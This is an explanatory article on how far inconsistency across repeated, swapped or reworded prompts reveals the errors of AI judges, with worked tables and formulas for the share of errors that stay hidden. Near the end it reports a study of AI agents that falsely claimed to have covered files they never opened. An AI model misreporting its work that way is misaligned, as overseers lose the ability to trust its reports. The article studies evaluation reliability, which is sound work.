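# Measuring how much of an AI judge's error is flagged by inconsistency and how much stays hidden

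## AI judges, consistency checks and the four possible outcomes

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to reward good answers while training new models. A verdict costs less than a cent and takes seconds, so judges now do much of the grading that human raters used to do.

AI judges make mistakes, and inconsistency is one warning sign that is easy to check. If someone asks a judge twice which of two answers is better and gets different replies, one of those replies must be wrong. But a judge can also give the same wrong reply every time, and then asking again doesn't reveal the error.

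Judging tasks mostly take one of three forms. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. In scoring, it gives a single answer a number, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In a pass-or-fail task, it returns one of two labels. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example of a pass-or-fail task. A news article describes a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast, but its summary describes a whale captured off the Western Isles, so the judge should label the summary inconsistent with the article.

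Checking whether a verdict is right requires a gold label, the verdict that counts as correct. For a maths problem, it can come from an answer key. For most uses of AI judges, such as deciding whether a reply is helpful or which of two essays is better, it has to come from human raters, who are slow and expensive. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed graduate-level researchers at 7.3 minutes per comparison when the two answers differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were close. They estimate that human experts would need about $82,000 and 100 days to make the 19,500 comparisons in one run of their test, which a cheap model makes for under $7.

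Human raters also disagree. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on 761 chatbot comparisons, each rated by at least two people, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. On that scale, 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual threshold. So gold labels tend to exist only for a small sample of what a judge grades, and some of those labels are doubtful.

### Three ways of asking again

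A consistency check gives the judge the same item more than once and compares the verdicts. A verdict is flipped if it changed between calls and stable if it stayed the same in every call. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict flipped. The smallest version, a two-call check, collects two verdicts per item.

The simplest consistency check repeats the identical prompt, so any change in the verdict comes from chance. Language models usually pick each next word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but small numerical differences between runs on a provider's servers can still change a verdict. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as a judge twice at temperature zero on the same 500 prompts. The outcome (win, tie or loss)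 changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models on their own hardware with no sampling, and no verdict changed when they repeated 100 comparisons. A repeat check would therefore flag none of those judges' errors.

Swapping the order of the two answers can be used only for pairwise choices. It tests for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The same four judges that never changed a verdict when a prompt was repeated changed between 19 and 47 out of 100 when the answers were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a similar gap in some of the 21 judges it tested. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts agreed almost perfectly across identical runs (0.992 out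 of 1), but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions.

The third check rewords the prompt or the rubric (the written grading criteria) without changing the meaning, which exposes sensitivity to phrasing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as one that asks whether a response is understandable and another that asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Five identical runs agreed at 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale that corrects for chance, but agreement across five wordings of the same task averaged about 0.40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80, so people saw little difference between the wordings.

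A consistency check has to keep the meaning the same, because some verdicts should change when a rubric moves from strict to lenient, and those changes are not evidence of error. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of judges that label text safe or unsafe, treats flips from unsafe to safe as the expected response to a more lenient policy.

Swaps and rewordings both involve a fresh call, so they also pick up chance variation. The safety study therefore counts only flips above each judge's own baseline from identical reruns. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do something similar and call the difference the excess. Subtracting the baseline makes sense for measuring how biased a judge is, but it is less useful for deciding which items to send to a human reviewer. Nobody can tell whether chance or position caused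 the flip on a single item, and the reviewer will want to see it either way. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines checks by crossing two answer orders with three versions of the rubric, which gives six verdicts per item and a chance to catch errors that any one check would miss.

### The four outcomes

Setting the result of a check beside the gold label puts each verdict in one of four cells: flipped and wrong, flipped and right, stable and wrong, stable and right. Suppose an AI judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers with no ties allowed, and a swap check runs every pair in both orders. The verdict flips on 120 pairs and stays the same on 880. With gold labels for all the pairs, the counts might look like this:

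| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Stable | 90 | 790 | 880 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The counts average the errors over the two orders. On a flipped pair the judge chose one answer in the first order and the other answer in the second, so exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong and the pair contributes half an error. That makes 60 errors from 120 flipped pairs, and no other result is possible. On a stable pair both verdicts are right or both are wrong. The 90 pairs where both are wrong are the stable errors, wrong verdicts that the judge repeats in every call of the check. The base error rate, the share of all the judge's verdicts that are wrong, is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. (Counting all 2,000 individual verdicts gives the same rate: 120 wrong ones on flipped pairs and 180 on stable pairs.)

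Someone has to pick one verdict per item to use, the deployed verdict. It could be the average over both orders, the first call, or a majority vote over several calls. If it is the first call, the flipped row need not split evenly between right and wrong, although in practice it may come close. Shaik and colleagues found that the first-order verdict was right on 47–51% of flipped pairs, depending on the judge.

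Ties and number scales are a more serious problem for the half-an-error rule, which holds only when there are two possible verdicts and two calls. A judge that moves from "A is better" to "tie" when B is better was wrong both times, and so was a judge that scored an answer 2 and then 3 when it deserved a 5.

The flip rate gives the row totals of this table and little else. From 120 flips in a two-call, two-option check, one can work out the top row without gold labels. The bottom row remains unknown because the flip rate is consistent with any number of errors from 0 to 880 among the 880 stable verdicts, although 880 would be absurd. The base error rate could therefore lie anywhere between 6% and 94%.

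When Lukassen and colleagues sent GPT-6.1 Sol the same preference questions twice, it changed 1.8% of its verdicts. It disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 24%, so it must have repeated most of its apparent errors. Some of those labels are questionable, since the answer marked as worse may be just as good, but a great many would have to be bad to explain the difference.

### How often judges flip

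In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks ranging from coding and writing to ethics. Each task had two answers of deliberately similar quality. Each judge compared them 50 times at temperature 1, with the order of the answers shuffled between trials. The mean flip rate across the two judges was 13.6%.

Few tasks had flip rates near that average. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 tasks, and the other did so on 10. The median flip rates were 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 tasks. One task reached 56%, which is possible only because the judge could call a tie. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the mean flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

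Yagubyan also defines the flip rate differently, as the share of trials on an item that depart from the majority verdict. This is smaller than the rate a two-call check would find. If 14% of trials on an item depart from the majority and there are no ties, two randomly chosen calls will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Because the order was shuffled, the figure reflects both chance and position bias.

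A bigger problem is that Yagubyan translates the result as 13.6 incorrect outcomes per 100 questions, although the study had no gold labels. It counted departures from the judge's own majority verdict, which can be wrong. On tasks where the verdict never flipped, this method counts zero errors even if the verdict was wrong.

Feng and colleagues built a larger test called Sage, which also uses no gold labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers per question in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. A pair counts as flipped when the two verdicts disagree, whether the cause is position or chance.

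| Judge | Flip rate, easy | Flip rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The paper's abstract reports nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but the detailed results support that figure only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human row, from a sample of 50 questions, is not quite comparable because different people judged the two orders of each pair, so it includes ordinary disagreement between raters.

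Every judge in Sage flipped more on the hard version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat flipped at least three times as often. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also links inconsistency to how close the two answers are. On subjective comparisons, flip rates can be high for every judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot responses that contain advertising, eight judges flipped on an average of 31.4% of swaps, and the steadiest judge flipped on 24.4%. A flip rate therefore depends on the items at least as much as on the judge, so two judges' flip rates are comparable only if both saw the same items.

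Across the thirteen models in Sage, the ranking by flip rate closely matched the ranking by error rate on a subset of questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). Someone choosing between judges can reasonably compare their flip rates on the same items, but a judge's flip rate does not show how many errors it makes.

The newest judges change their verdicts less often than older ones. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, five models from 2026 changed roughly 2–9% of their verdicts on preference questions when the same prompt was resent. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100, compared with 37 and 21 more for two judges from 2024. The 2026 models' total flip rate on a swap is therefore between about 2% and 15%.

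Norman and colleagues report a median swap flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human labels, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness. On MT-Bench, their judges disagreed with the human label on 15–21% of pairs, excluding pairs that humans called a tie. The 12% flip rate and 15% base error rate in the worked example are ordinary for a judge of this kind.

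## Error rates on flipped and on stable verdicts

A consistency check helps find errors only if the judge is wrong more often when its verdict flips than when it stays the same. The four-outcome table gives both rates. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the judge was wrong on 60 of the 120 flipped pairs and 90 of the 880 stable pairs, so its error rate given a flip was 50% and its stable error rate was 10.2%.

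The error rate is 39.8 percentage points higher for flipped verdicts than for stable ones, or 4.9 times as high. The odds ratio, another common comparison, is 8.8. It is the odds of a wrong verdict in the flipped row (60 wrong to 60 right) divided by the odds in the stable row (90 wrong to 790 right).

An odds ratio of 8.8 means that the odds of error are 8.8 times as high for flipped verdicts as for stable ones, not that flipped verdicts are almost nine times as likely to be wrong. The odds ratio has the advantage of being the same whether one counts errors or correct verdicts, whereas the ratio of probabilities changes. In the same table, flipped verdicts are 4.9 times as likely to be wrong (50% against 10.2%), but stable verdicts are only 1.8 times as likely to be right (89.8% against 50%).

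Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, filled in a table of this kind with real counts. Despite the title, they tested models answering finance questions, not models judging. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with the options reordered or the question paraphrased. An answer counted as consistent if the agreement score across the set reached 0.8 out of 1. (By the paper's formula for multiple choice, a single dissenting answer out of four already brings the score down to 0.59.)

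| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 801 | 1,577 | 33.7% |
| Consistent | 1,213 | 19,579 | 5.8% |

The odds ratio here is 8.2, close to the 8.8 in the worked example, but both error rates are much lower. An odds ratio alone doesn't show how far to trust a stable verdict, so a study should report both error rates. The 33.7% error rate on flipped verdicts is well below the worked example's 50% because 50% is guaranteed only when the check uses two calls and two options.

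### The two-call identity

The half-an-error rule from the worked example holds for any two-call check with two possible verdicts. An item that is wrong both times adds a whole error, and all other items add nothing. So:

base error rate = ½ × flip rate + share of items wrong in both calls

In the worked example, this gives 15% = 6% + 9%. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, use the same identity for collections of classifiers that vote on a binary question, and credit it to Lacasse and colleagues. In their version, the voters' average error equals their joint error (how often two randomly drawn voters are both wrong) plus half their disagreement. Repeated calls to one judge can be treated as the voters.

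Nothing in the derivation depends on how good the judge is. A nearly perfect judge and one that guesses at random both have an error rate of exactly 50% on flipped items, averaged over both calls. A study that reports this figure as a finding about its judge has only rediscovered the arithmetic. Judges differ in their stable error rate, which follows from rearranging the identity:

stable error rate = (base error rate − ½ × flip rate) ÷ (1 − flip rate)

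A second judge with the same 120 flips but 240 stable errors instead of 90 is also wrong on 50% of flipped pairs, but it is wrong on 27.3% of stable ones, so the ratio between the two rates drops from 4.9 to 1.8. The error rate on flipped pairs is always 50% in this setting, so the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio add no information beyond the stable error rate. If the base error rate is above 50%, as it might be on trick questions, the stable error rate is above 50% too, and flipped verdicts are more likely to be correct than stable ones.

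The formula gives a rough estimate for current judges. The median judge tested by Norman and colleagues flipped on 9% of swaps on MT-Bench, where error rates were 15–21%. A judge with that flip rate and an error rate in that range would be wrong on about 12–18% of its stable verdicts.

Repeating the identical prompt can also expose only a limited share of errors. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) proves that the disagreement rate between two independent draws can't exceed 2 × E × (1 − E), where E is the average error rate. A judge with a 15% error rate can therefore flip on at most 25.5% of items, and must get at least 2.25% wrong both times. The flip rate reaches this cap only if the judge is equally likely to err on every item. Real judges are much more likely to err on some items than on others, so they flip less and repeat more of their errors.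 The cap doesn't apply to a swap check. A judge that always picks the first answer has an error rate of 50%, which would cap its flip rate at 50%, but it flips on every pair when the answers are swapped.

### What depends on the deployed verdict

The 50% error rate is an average over both calls, and the rate can differ depending on which verdict is deployed. The table shows the results of four rules for choosing that verdict, applied to the same 1,000 pairs.

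| Rule | Errors on the 120 flipped pairs | Error rate on flipped pairs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders | 60 | 50% | 15.0% |
| Use the first order only | 59–64 | 49–53% | 14.9–15.4% |
| Count every flip as an error | 120 | 100% | 21.0% |
| Drop flipped pairs | – | – | 10.2% of 880 pairs |

The second row uses the range that Shaik and colleagues measured for their four judges. With identical prompts, the two calls are interchangeable, so the first should be wrong on half of the flipped items, apart from sampling noise. That share may not be half if the prompts are swapped or reworded.

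The third row follows the rule in *JudgeBench* (2024). Each of its pairs has one objectively correct answer, and the judge sees the pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as incorrect because the judge is guessing or can't tell the answers apart. This is a reasonable way to score ability, but it overstates how often a single call to the judge gives a wrong verdict (21% instead of 15%). It also makes the error rate given a flip 100% by definition, so that rate is no more informative than the 50%. Germain and colleagues face the same choice when a vote ties. They count a tie as a full error but note that it could also count as half an error.

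The rule in the fourth row keeps a winner only when the judge picks the same one in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, attributes this rule to MT-Bench and points out its drawback. One of the study's judges, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 10.5% when the same prompt was sent again. The rule would leave that judge with a verdict on at most 39% of pairs.

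Sometimes the deployed verdict isn't one of the calls used to check consistency. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores a judge's correctness on a single call at temperature zero, then measures inconsistency on five separate calls at temperature 1. Suppose the judge is right about some item on 80% of calls at temperature 1. Two such calls will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), but the temperature-zero call should normally return the most likely verdict, which is the right one. The error rate on flipped items will be well under 50% if most unstable items are like this, and over 50% if the judge's most likely verdict is wrong on most of them.

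### Majorities of three or more calls

When the deployed verdict is the majority of three calls, an item counts as flipped if the vote splits two to one. Suppose each call has the same probability p of being wrong on a given item, independently of the others. The vote splits with probability 3p(1 − p), and it splits with a wrong majority with probability 3p²(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first shows that a split vote gives the wrong verdict with probability p. Unlike the two-call figure, this one depends on the judge. A split vote is wrong 20% of the time on an item that a single call gets wrong 20% of the time, and 70% of the time on an item that a single call gets wrong 70% of the time.

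Voting can lower or raise the overall error rate. Germain and colleagues show that a majority is wrong at most twice as often as a single call, and that it can be far more accurate. If a judge had a 49% chance of error on every item, the majority of a large enough number of calls would be almost always right. If it instead had a 51% chance of error on 30% of items and were always right on the rest, a single call would be wrong about 15% of the time, and the majority of a very large number of calls would be wrong 30% of the time.

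Real judges fall between these extremes. A judge usually gets some items wrong on every call, and more votes don't correct those errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that juries made of repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated. In the worked example, a third call would split the vote on some of the 90 stable errors and leave the rest unchanged.

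Adding calls also changes which items count as flipped. If one dissenting vote out of ten is enough, an item with a 5% chance of error per call gets flagged 40% of the time, even though its majority verdict is almost always right. As more items like this are flagged, the error rate of the flagged group drops. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The flip rate was 4.9% over all comparisons and about 40% over those that ever changed, which implies that about 12% changed at least once. This dilution probably explains part of the 33.7% in the finance study, since one altered question out of three was enough to mark a correct original answer as inconsistent.

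### Ties and more than two options

With three or more possible verdicts, a judge can flip from one wrong answer to another. The error rate on flipped items, averaged over two calls, can then be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and the identity gains a term:

base error rate = stable errors + ½ × flip rate + ½ × share of items that flip between two wrong verdicts

Suppose both verdicts are wrong on 20 of the 120 flipped pairs. Those pairs contribute 20 errors and the other 100 contribute 50, so the error rate on flipped pairs is 58%. In this case the rate is somewhat informative, because it shows how often the judge gives two different wrong verdicts. However, the flip rate no longer determines the top row of the table, so filling it in requires gold labels for the flipped items as well as the stable ones.

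Part of the identity holds for any number of options. Two different verdicts can't both be right, so the base error rate is always at least half the flip rate. Even without gold labels, we can therefore conclude that the image judge qwen3.5 was wrong on at least 30% of its verdicts, averaged over the two orders.

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, a change from 7 to 8 may not matter. So whoever runs the check has to choose how far a score can move before it counts as a flip, and how far it can be from the gold score before it counts as an error. Both choices change every rate in this section.

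### When the second prompt is harder than the first

A consistency check assumes that its prompts are equally good ways of asking the same question. Suppose instead that the 120 flips come from a rewording that makes the judge less accurate, so that the original prompt gives the right verdict on 90 of them and the rewording on the other 30. The error rate on flipped pairs is still 50% averaged over both prompts, but it is only 25% for the deployed verdict, which comes from the original prompt. The stable error rate is 10.2%, so the error rate on flipped pairs is 2.4 times as high instead of 4.9 times, and a reviewer who reads all 120 flagged pairs finds 30 errors instead of 60.

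If the deployed prompt is the confusing one, the error rate on flipped pairs is 75% and the check looks excellent. But switching prompts would be better, because it cuts the overall error rate from 18% to 12% without any reviewing.

Badly built tests do produce this kind of imbalance. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a prompt set in which one fact-checking template reversed the meaning of the answers, which raised every judge's measured disagreement. The set also always put the correct answer first in its pairwise items, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. Swapping the answers would flip all of that judge's verdicts. If accuracy were scored only on the original order, the error rate on flipped items would be 0%, and the swap check would seem to flag only correct verdicts. Randomising which answer comes first prevents this.

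### Ding's audit of agreement and correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well agreement predicts correctness on a much larger scale, though the models were answering questions, not judging. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, drawing 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The most common of the 50 answers was the deployed answer, and agreement was the share of the 50 that matched it.

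Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20–0.38 on GPQA and 0.31–0.59 on AIME, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement therefore carries some information about correctness. The correlations were probably higher on AIME because 50 answers can easily agree on the same wrong option out of four, but are much less likely to agree on the same wrong number out of a thousand. A judge choosing between two answers is closer to the GPQA case because it has few options.

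The conditional error rates on GPQA are more useful than the correlations. Ding gives the error rate for answers with at least 80% agreement, and the rate for the remaining answers follows from the overall error rate.

| Model on GPQA | Overall error rate | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on those | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
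| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself the most, but 48% of its high-agreement answers (those where at least 40 of 50 matched) were wrong. That rate is high mostly because the questions were hard for this model, which got 52% wrong overall. The bigger problem is that its error rate was only four percentage points lower when agreement was high, compared with 14 points lower for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning.

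Some of this agreement came from the order of the options, an effect that repeating an identical prompt can't reveal. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content across all orderings only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1's only 56% of the time.

The comparison between models calls for caution because participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding also notes that a minority of GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which makes confident answers look worse than they are. In a smaller rerun with fixed versions and 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (81% of answers reached 80% agreement, against 63% for mini) but was no more accurate. The gap in correlation was small (0.35 against 0.41) and could easily be chance. The evidence that GPT-4.1 agrees with itself more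 without being more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that agreement is a worse predictor for GPT-4.1.

Ding found a similar pattern in three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, more than any other model in the study. It was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%), and its agreement correlated less strongly with correctness (0.44 against 0.74).

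### Why near-perfect agreement is a weak signal

Most of the explanation is arithmetic. If a judge almost never flips, its stable verdicts are almost all of its verdicts, so the stable error rate has to be close to the base error rate. For two calls and two options, the gap between them is:

base error rate − stable error rate = flip rate × (½ − base error rate) ÷ (1 − flip rate)

In the worked example, the error rate on stable verdicts is 4.8 percentage points below the overall rate. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference is about half a point. It changed 1.8% of its verdicts in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, and its error rate, measured as disagreement with the labels, was about 24% overall and 23.5% on stable verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between identical runs in Ayyagari's study, so its error rate on stable verdicts can be at most 0.13 points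 below its overall rate, however accurate it is.

Something similar happens when agreement is a number instead of a yes-or-no result. GPT-4.1's average agreement on GPQA was 89%, so most answers scored near the top of the scale, too close together for agreement to rank them reliably.

A judge can also have a low flip rate because it favors one answer, whether or not that answer is right. In MCJudgeBench, judges decide whether a response meets each instruction, and 555 of the 653 correct labels are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would never flip, but it would be wrong 15% of the time. Ding suggests that training a model on human feedback may concentrate its answers on one option without making that option more likely to be right, though the audit didn't test this.

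The errors that remain in larger models may also be harder to catch this way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes on science and trivia questions, drawing 15 samples in addition to each model's temperature-zero answer. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as common or rose slightly. These models were also answering questions rather than judging, but if judges behave the same way, better judges will flip less without making fewer stable errors.

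A consistent judge can still be excellent, such as one with a 2% base error rate and a 0.13% flip rate. Its flipped verdicts are about 26 times as likely to be wrong as its stable ones, but they contain only about 3% of its errors, so reviewing them would barely improve the results.

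## The share of all errors that sits in stable verdicts

Someone who plans to review only the flipped verdicts needs to know what fraction of the judge's errors the review will miss. This fraction is the hidden share, and it consists of the stable errors. The remaining errors fall on flipped items and make up the flagged share.

In the example of 1,000 pairs, the judge makes 150 errors and repeats 90 of them in both orders, so the hidden share is 60% and the flagged share is 40%. This may look odd, since a stable verdict is right 90% of the time and a flipped one only half the time. But there are 880 stable pairs and only 120 flipped ones, and a 10% error rate on 880 pairs produces more errors than a 50% error rate on 120:

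hidden share = share of verdicts that are stable × stable error rate ÷ base error rate

In this example, stable verdicts contain 0.88 × 10.2% ÷ 15%, or 60%, of all errors. The consistency check is still useful, because a reviewer who reads the 120 flipped pairs finds 40% of the errors, while one who reads 120 random pairs would expect to find 12%. But correcting every error in the flipped pairs only lowers the judge's error rate from 15% to 9%.

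Dividing the two-call identity by the base error rate gives a formula that needs only two numbers:

hidden share = 1 − flip rate ÷ (2 × base error rate)

With a 12% flip rate and a 15% base error rate, the hidden share is 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.30, again 60%. The formula assumes two calls, two possible verdicts and a deployed verdict that averages over both calls. If ties are possible, the check flags more errors than the formula implies, so the true hidden share is lower.

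The hidden share also depends on what counts as an error. Using only the first order changes it little (58–60% with the range that Shaik and colleagues measured). Counting every flip as a full error, as JudgeBench does, raises the total to 210 errors and lowers the hidden share to 43%, although the verdicts are the same.

A better judge can have a higher hidden share than a worse one. A judge that tosses a coin on every call has a 50% error rate, a 50% flip rate and a hidden share of 50%, while the much better judge in the example has a hidden share of 60%. The hidden share can also rise as models improve. In tests by Tan and colleagues, larger models made fewer errors overall, but repeated errors made up a larger share of them.

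### How more calls change the hidden share

Suppose an AI judge grades 1,000 answers as pass or fail and its calls are independent. On each call, it has a 2% chance of being wrong about each of 780 answers, a 40% chance for 160 harder ones, and a 95% chance for the last 60, perhaps because it has misunderstood something. Grading each answer once produces about 137 errors on average (16 + 64 + 57). The table shows what happens when the deployed verdict is a single call and a check flags every answer on which any repeated calls disagree.

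| Calls per item | Items flagged | Error rate on flagged items | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 17% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 23% | 38% | 35% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 26% |
| 20 | 46% | 25% | 16% |

Going from two calls to ten cuts the hidden share by more than half, mostly because the check flags nearly all of the 160 harder items. It also flags 143 of the 780 easy ones, up from 31, so the reviewer has almost three times as many items to read and finds fewer errors per item. A hidden share is therefore hard to interpret without the number of calls and the share of items flagged.

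Someone who pays for ten calls would probably deploy the majority vote instead of a single call. Voting reduces errors from 137 to about 103, but the 36 unanimous errors remain, so the share of errors that inconsistency can't flag rises from 26% to 35%.

The check doesn't have to insist on a unanimous vote. With the same ten calls and a majority verdict, the results depend on how much agreement is enough to accept an item:

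| Verdict accepted if | Items flagged | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 calls agree | 33% | 35% |
| At least 9 agree | 17% | 54% |
| At least 8 agree | 13% | 60% |

Treating nine-to-one splits as stable halves the reviewer's work but leaves 19 more errors unreviewed. There are 156 such items, so the majority is wrong on 12% of them, barely more than the 10% for all items. Most of the lone dissents are slips on easy items. A few are correct votes on items the judge nearly always gets wrong, and the vote count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

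### What more calls can never expose

In the example, the judge could return either verdict on any item, so with enough calls the check would flag all 1,000 items, and so all the errors. But if the 60 worst items had a 100% chance of error instead of 95%, the hidden share would stay at or above 43% however many calls the check used.

These repeated errors can come from a misread rubric or missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges without a reference answer agree with finance experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. A judge that would answer a question incorrectly will tend to prefer the response that matches its wrong answer, and asking again won't help. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as a possible source of such errors, but they didn't test this.

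*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows that repeating a prompt can reveal little inconsistency in a judge's verdicts. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read reports by AI agents that had not opened every file they were supposed to cover. It decided whether each agent admitted this in its report, left it out or falsely claimed to have covered everything. The judge received each of 774 cases eight times with an identical prompt and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of them (91.1%).

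Only 69 cases could therefore be flagged, and about 2.3% of verdicts differed from the majority for their case. If the majority was right in all 69 cases and the judge has a 15% error rate (an assumption, since this test had no gold labels), about 85% of its errors are hidden. Resampling the eight verdicts moved the study's main rates by less than a percentage point. This rules out chance variation in the judge as an explanation for the results, as the test was meant to do, but the judge could still consistently mistake an omission for a false claim.

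Using different prompts doesn't always expose stable errors either. In Ding's question-answering audit, several participants often ran the same question with their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, meaning at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were correct. The figure for the smaller models was 8–15%.

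### Hidden errors in financial questions

Zhang and colleagues focused on the hidden share of errors in their study of models answering (not judging) financial questions. They took 200 questions from each of four datasets, three of them multiple choice, and altered each question in up to ten ways, such as translating it or adding irrelevant text. This gave 23,170 observations, each a question paired with one kind of alteration.

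The two models were wrong on 8.7% of observations. Accepting only answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 keeps 89.7% of all answers and lowers the error rate to 5.8%, but the accepted answers still contain 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%). The hidden share is the same as in the worked example, although the base error rate here is much lower.

The observations are far from independent, because they come from only 800 questions, each appearing about 29 times on average. At an 8.7% error rate, each model would miss roughly 70 questions, and each of those could be counted up to 30 times, once for every combination of alteration and test set-up. The 60% is therefore based on much less evidence than 2,014 independent errors would provide, and the paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the observations as independent.

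The hidden share also varied a lot between datasets, even though the error rates were all around 8–9%:

| Dataset | Errors | Errors among accepted answers | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 (multiple choice) | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 (multiple choice) | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT (multiple choice) | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (free-form calculation) | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The FinQA result is surprising because models that aren't choosing from a list have many more ways to be wrong, so their wrong answers should agree less often. The models may have made the same calculation mistake every time, for example by reading the wrong row of a table. Some gold answers may also be wrong, which would make correct, stable answers look like stable errors and tend to inflate the hidden share. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

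Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the accepted errors repeated one identical wrong answer across all the variants, and treat this as the main evidence that the errors are stable and not borderline. The figure is probably less informative than it looks. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, the consistency score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.59 or 1, so a score of at least 0.8 requires four identical answers.

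The counts support this reading. The paper reports identical answers in 942 cases, which is exactly the number of accepted errors from the three multiple-choice datasets (248 + 317 + 377). The remaining 271 are the FinQA errors. So 77.7% appears to be the share of accepted errors that came from multiple-choice questions. It doesn't measure how often the free-form answers really varied.

The same arithmetic affects the threshold. The paper finds that errors among accepted answers fall from 7.2% of observations at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% at 1.0, which lowers the hidden share from 83% to 58%. The curve is almost flat above 0.6, and the paper concludes that the errors don't depend on where the threshold is. For multiple choice, though, no score lies between 0.59 and 1, so every threshold in that range accepts the same answers. A finer score, from ten or fifty calls, would give the threshold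 more values to separate, as in the ten-call example above.

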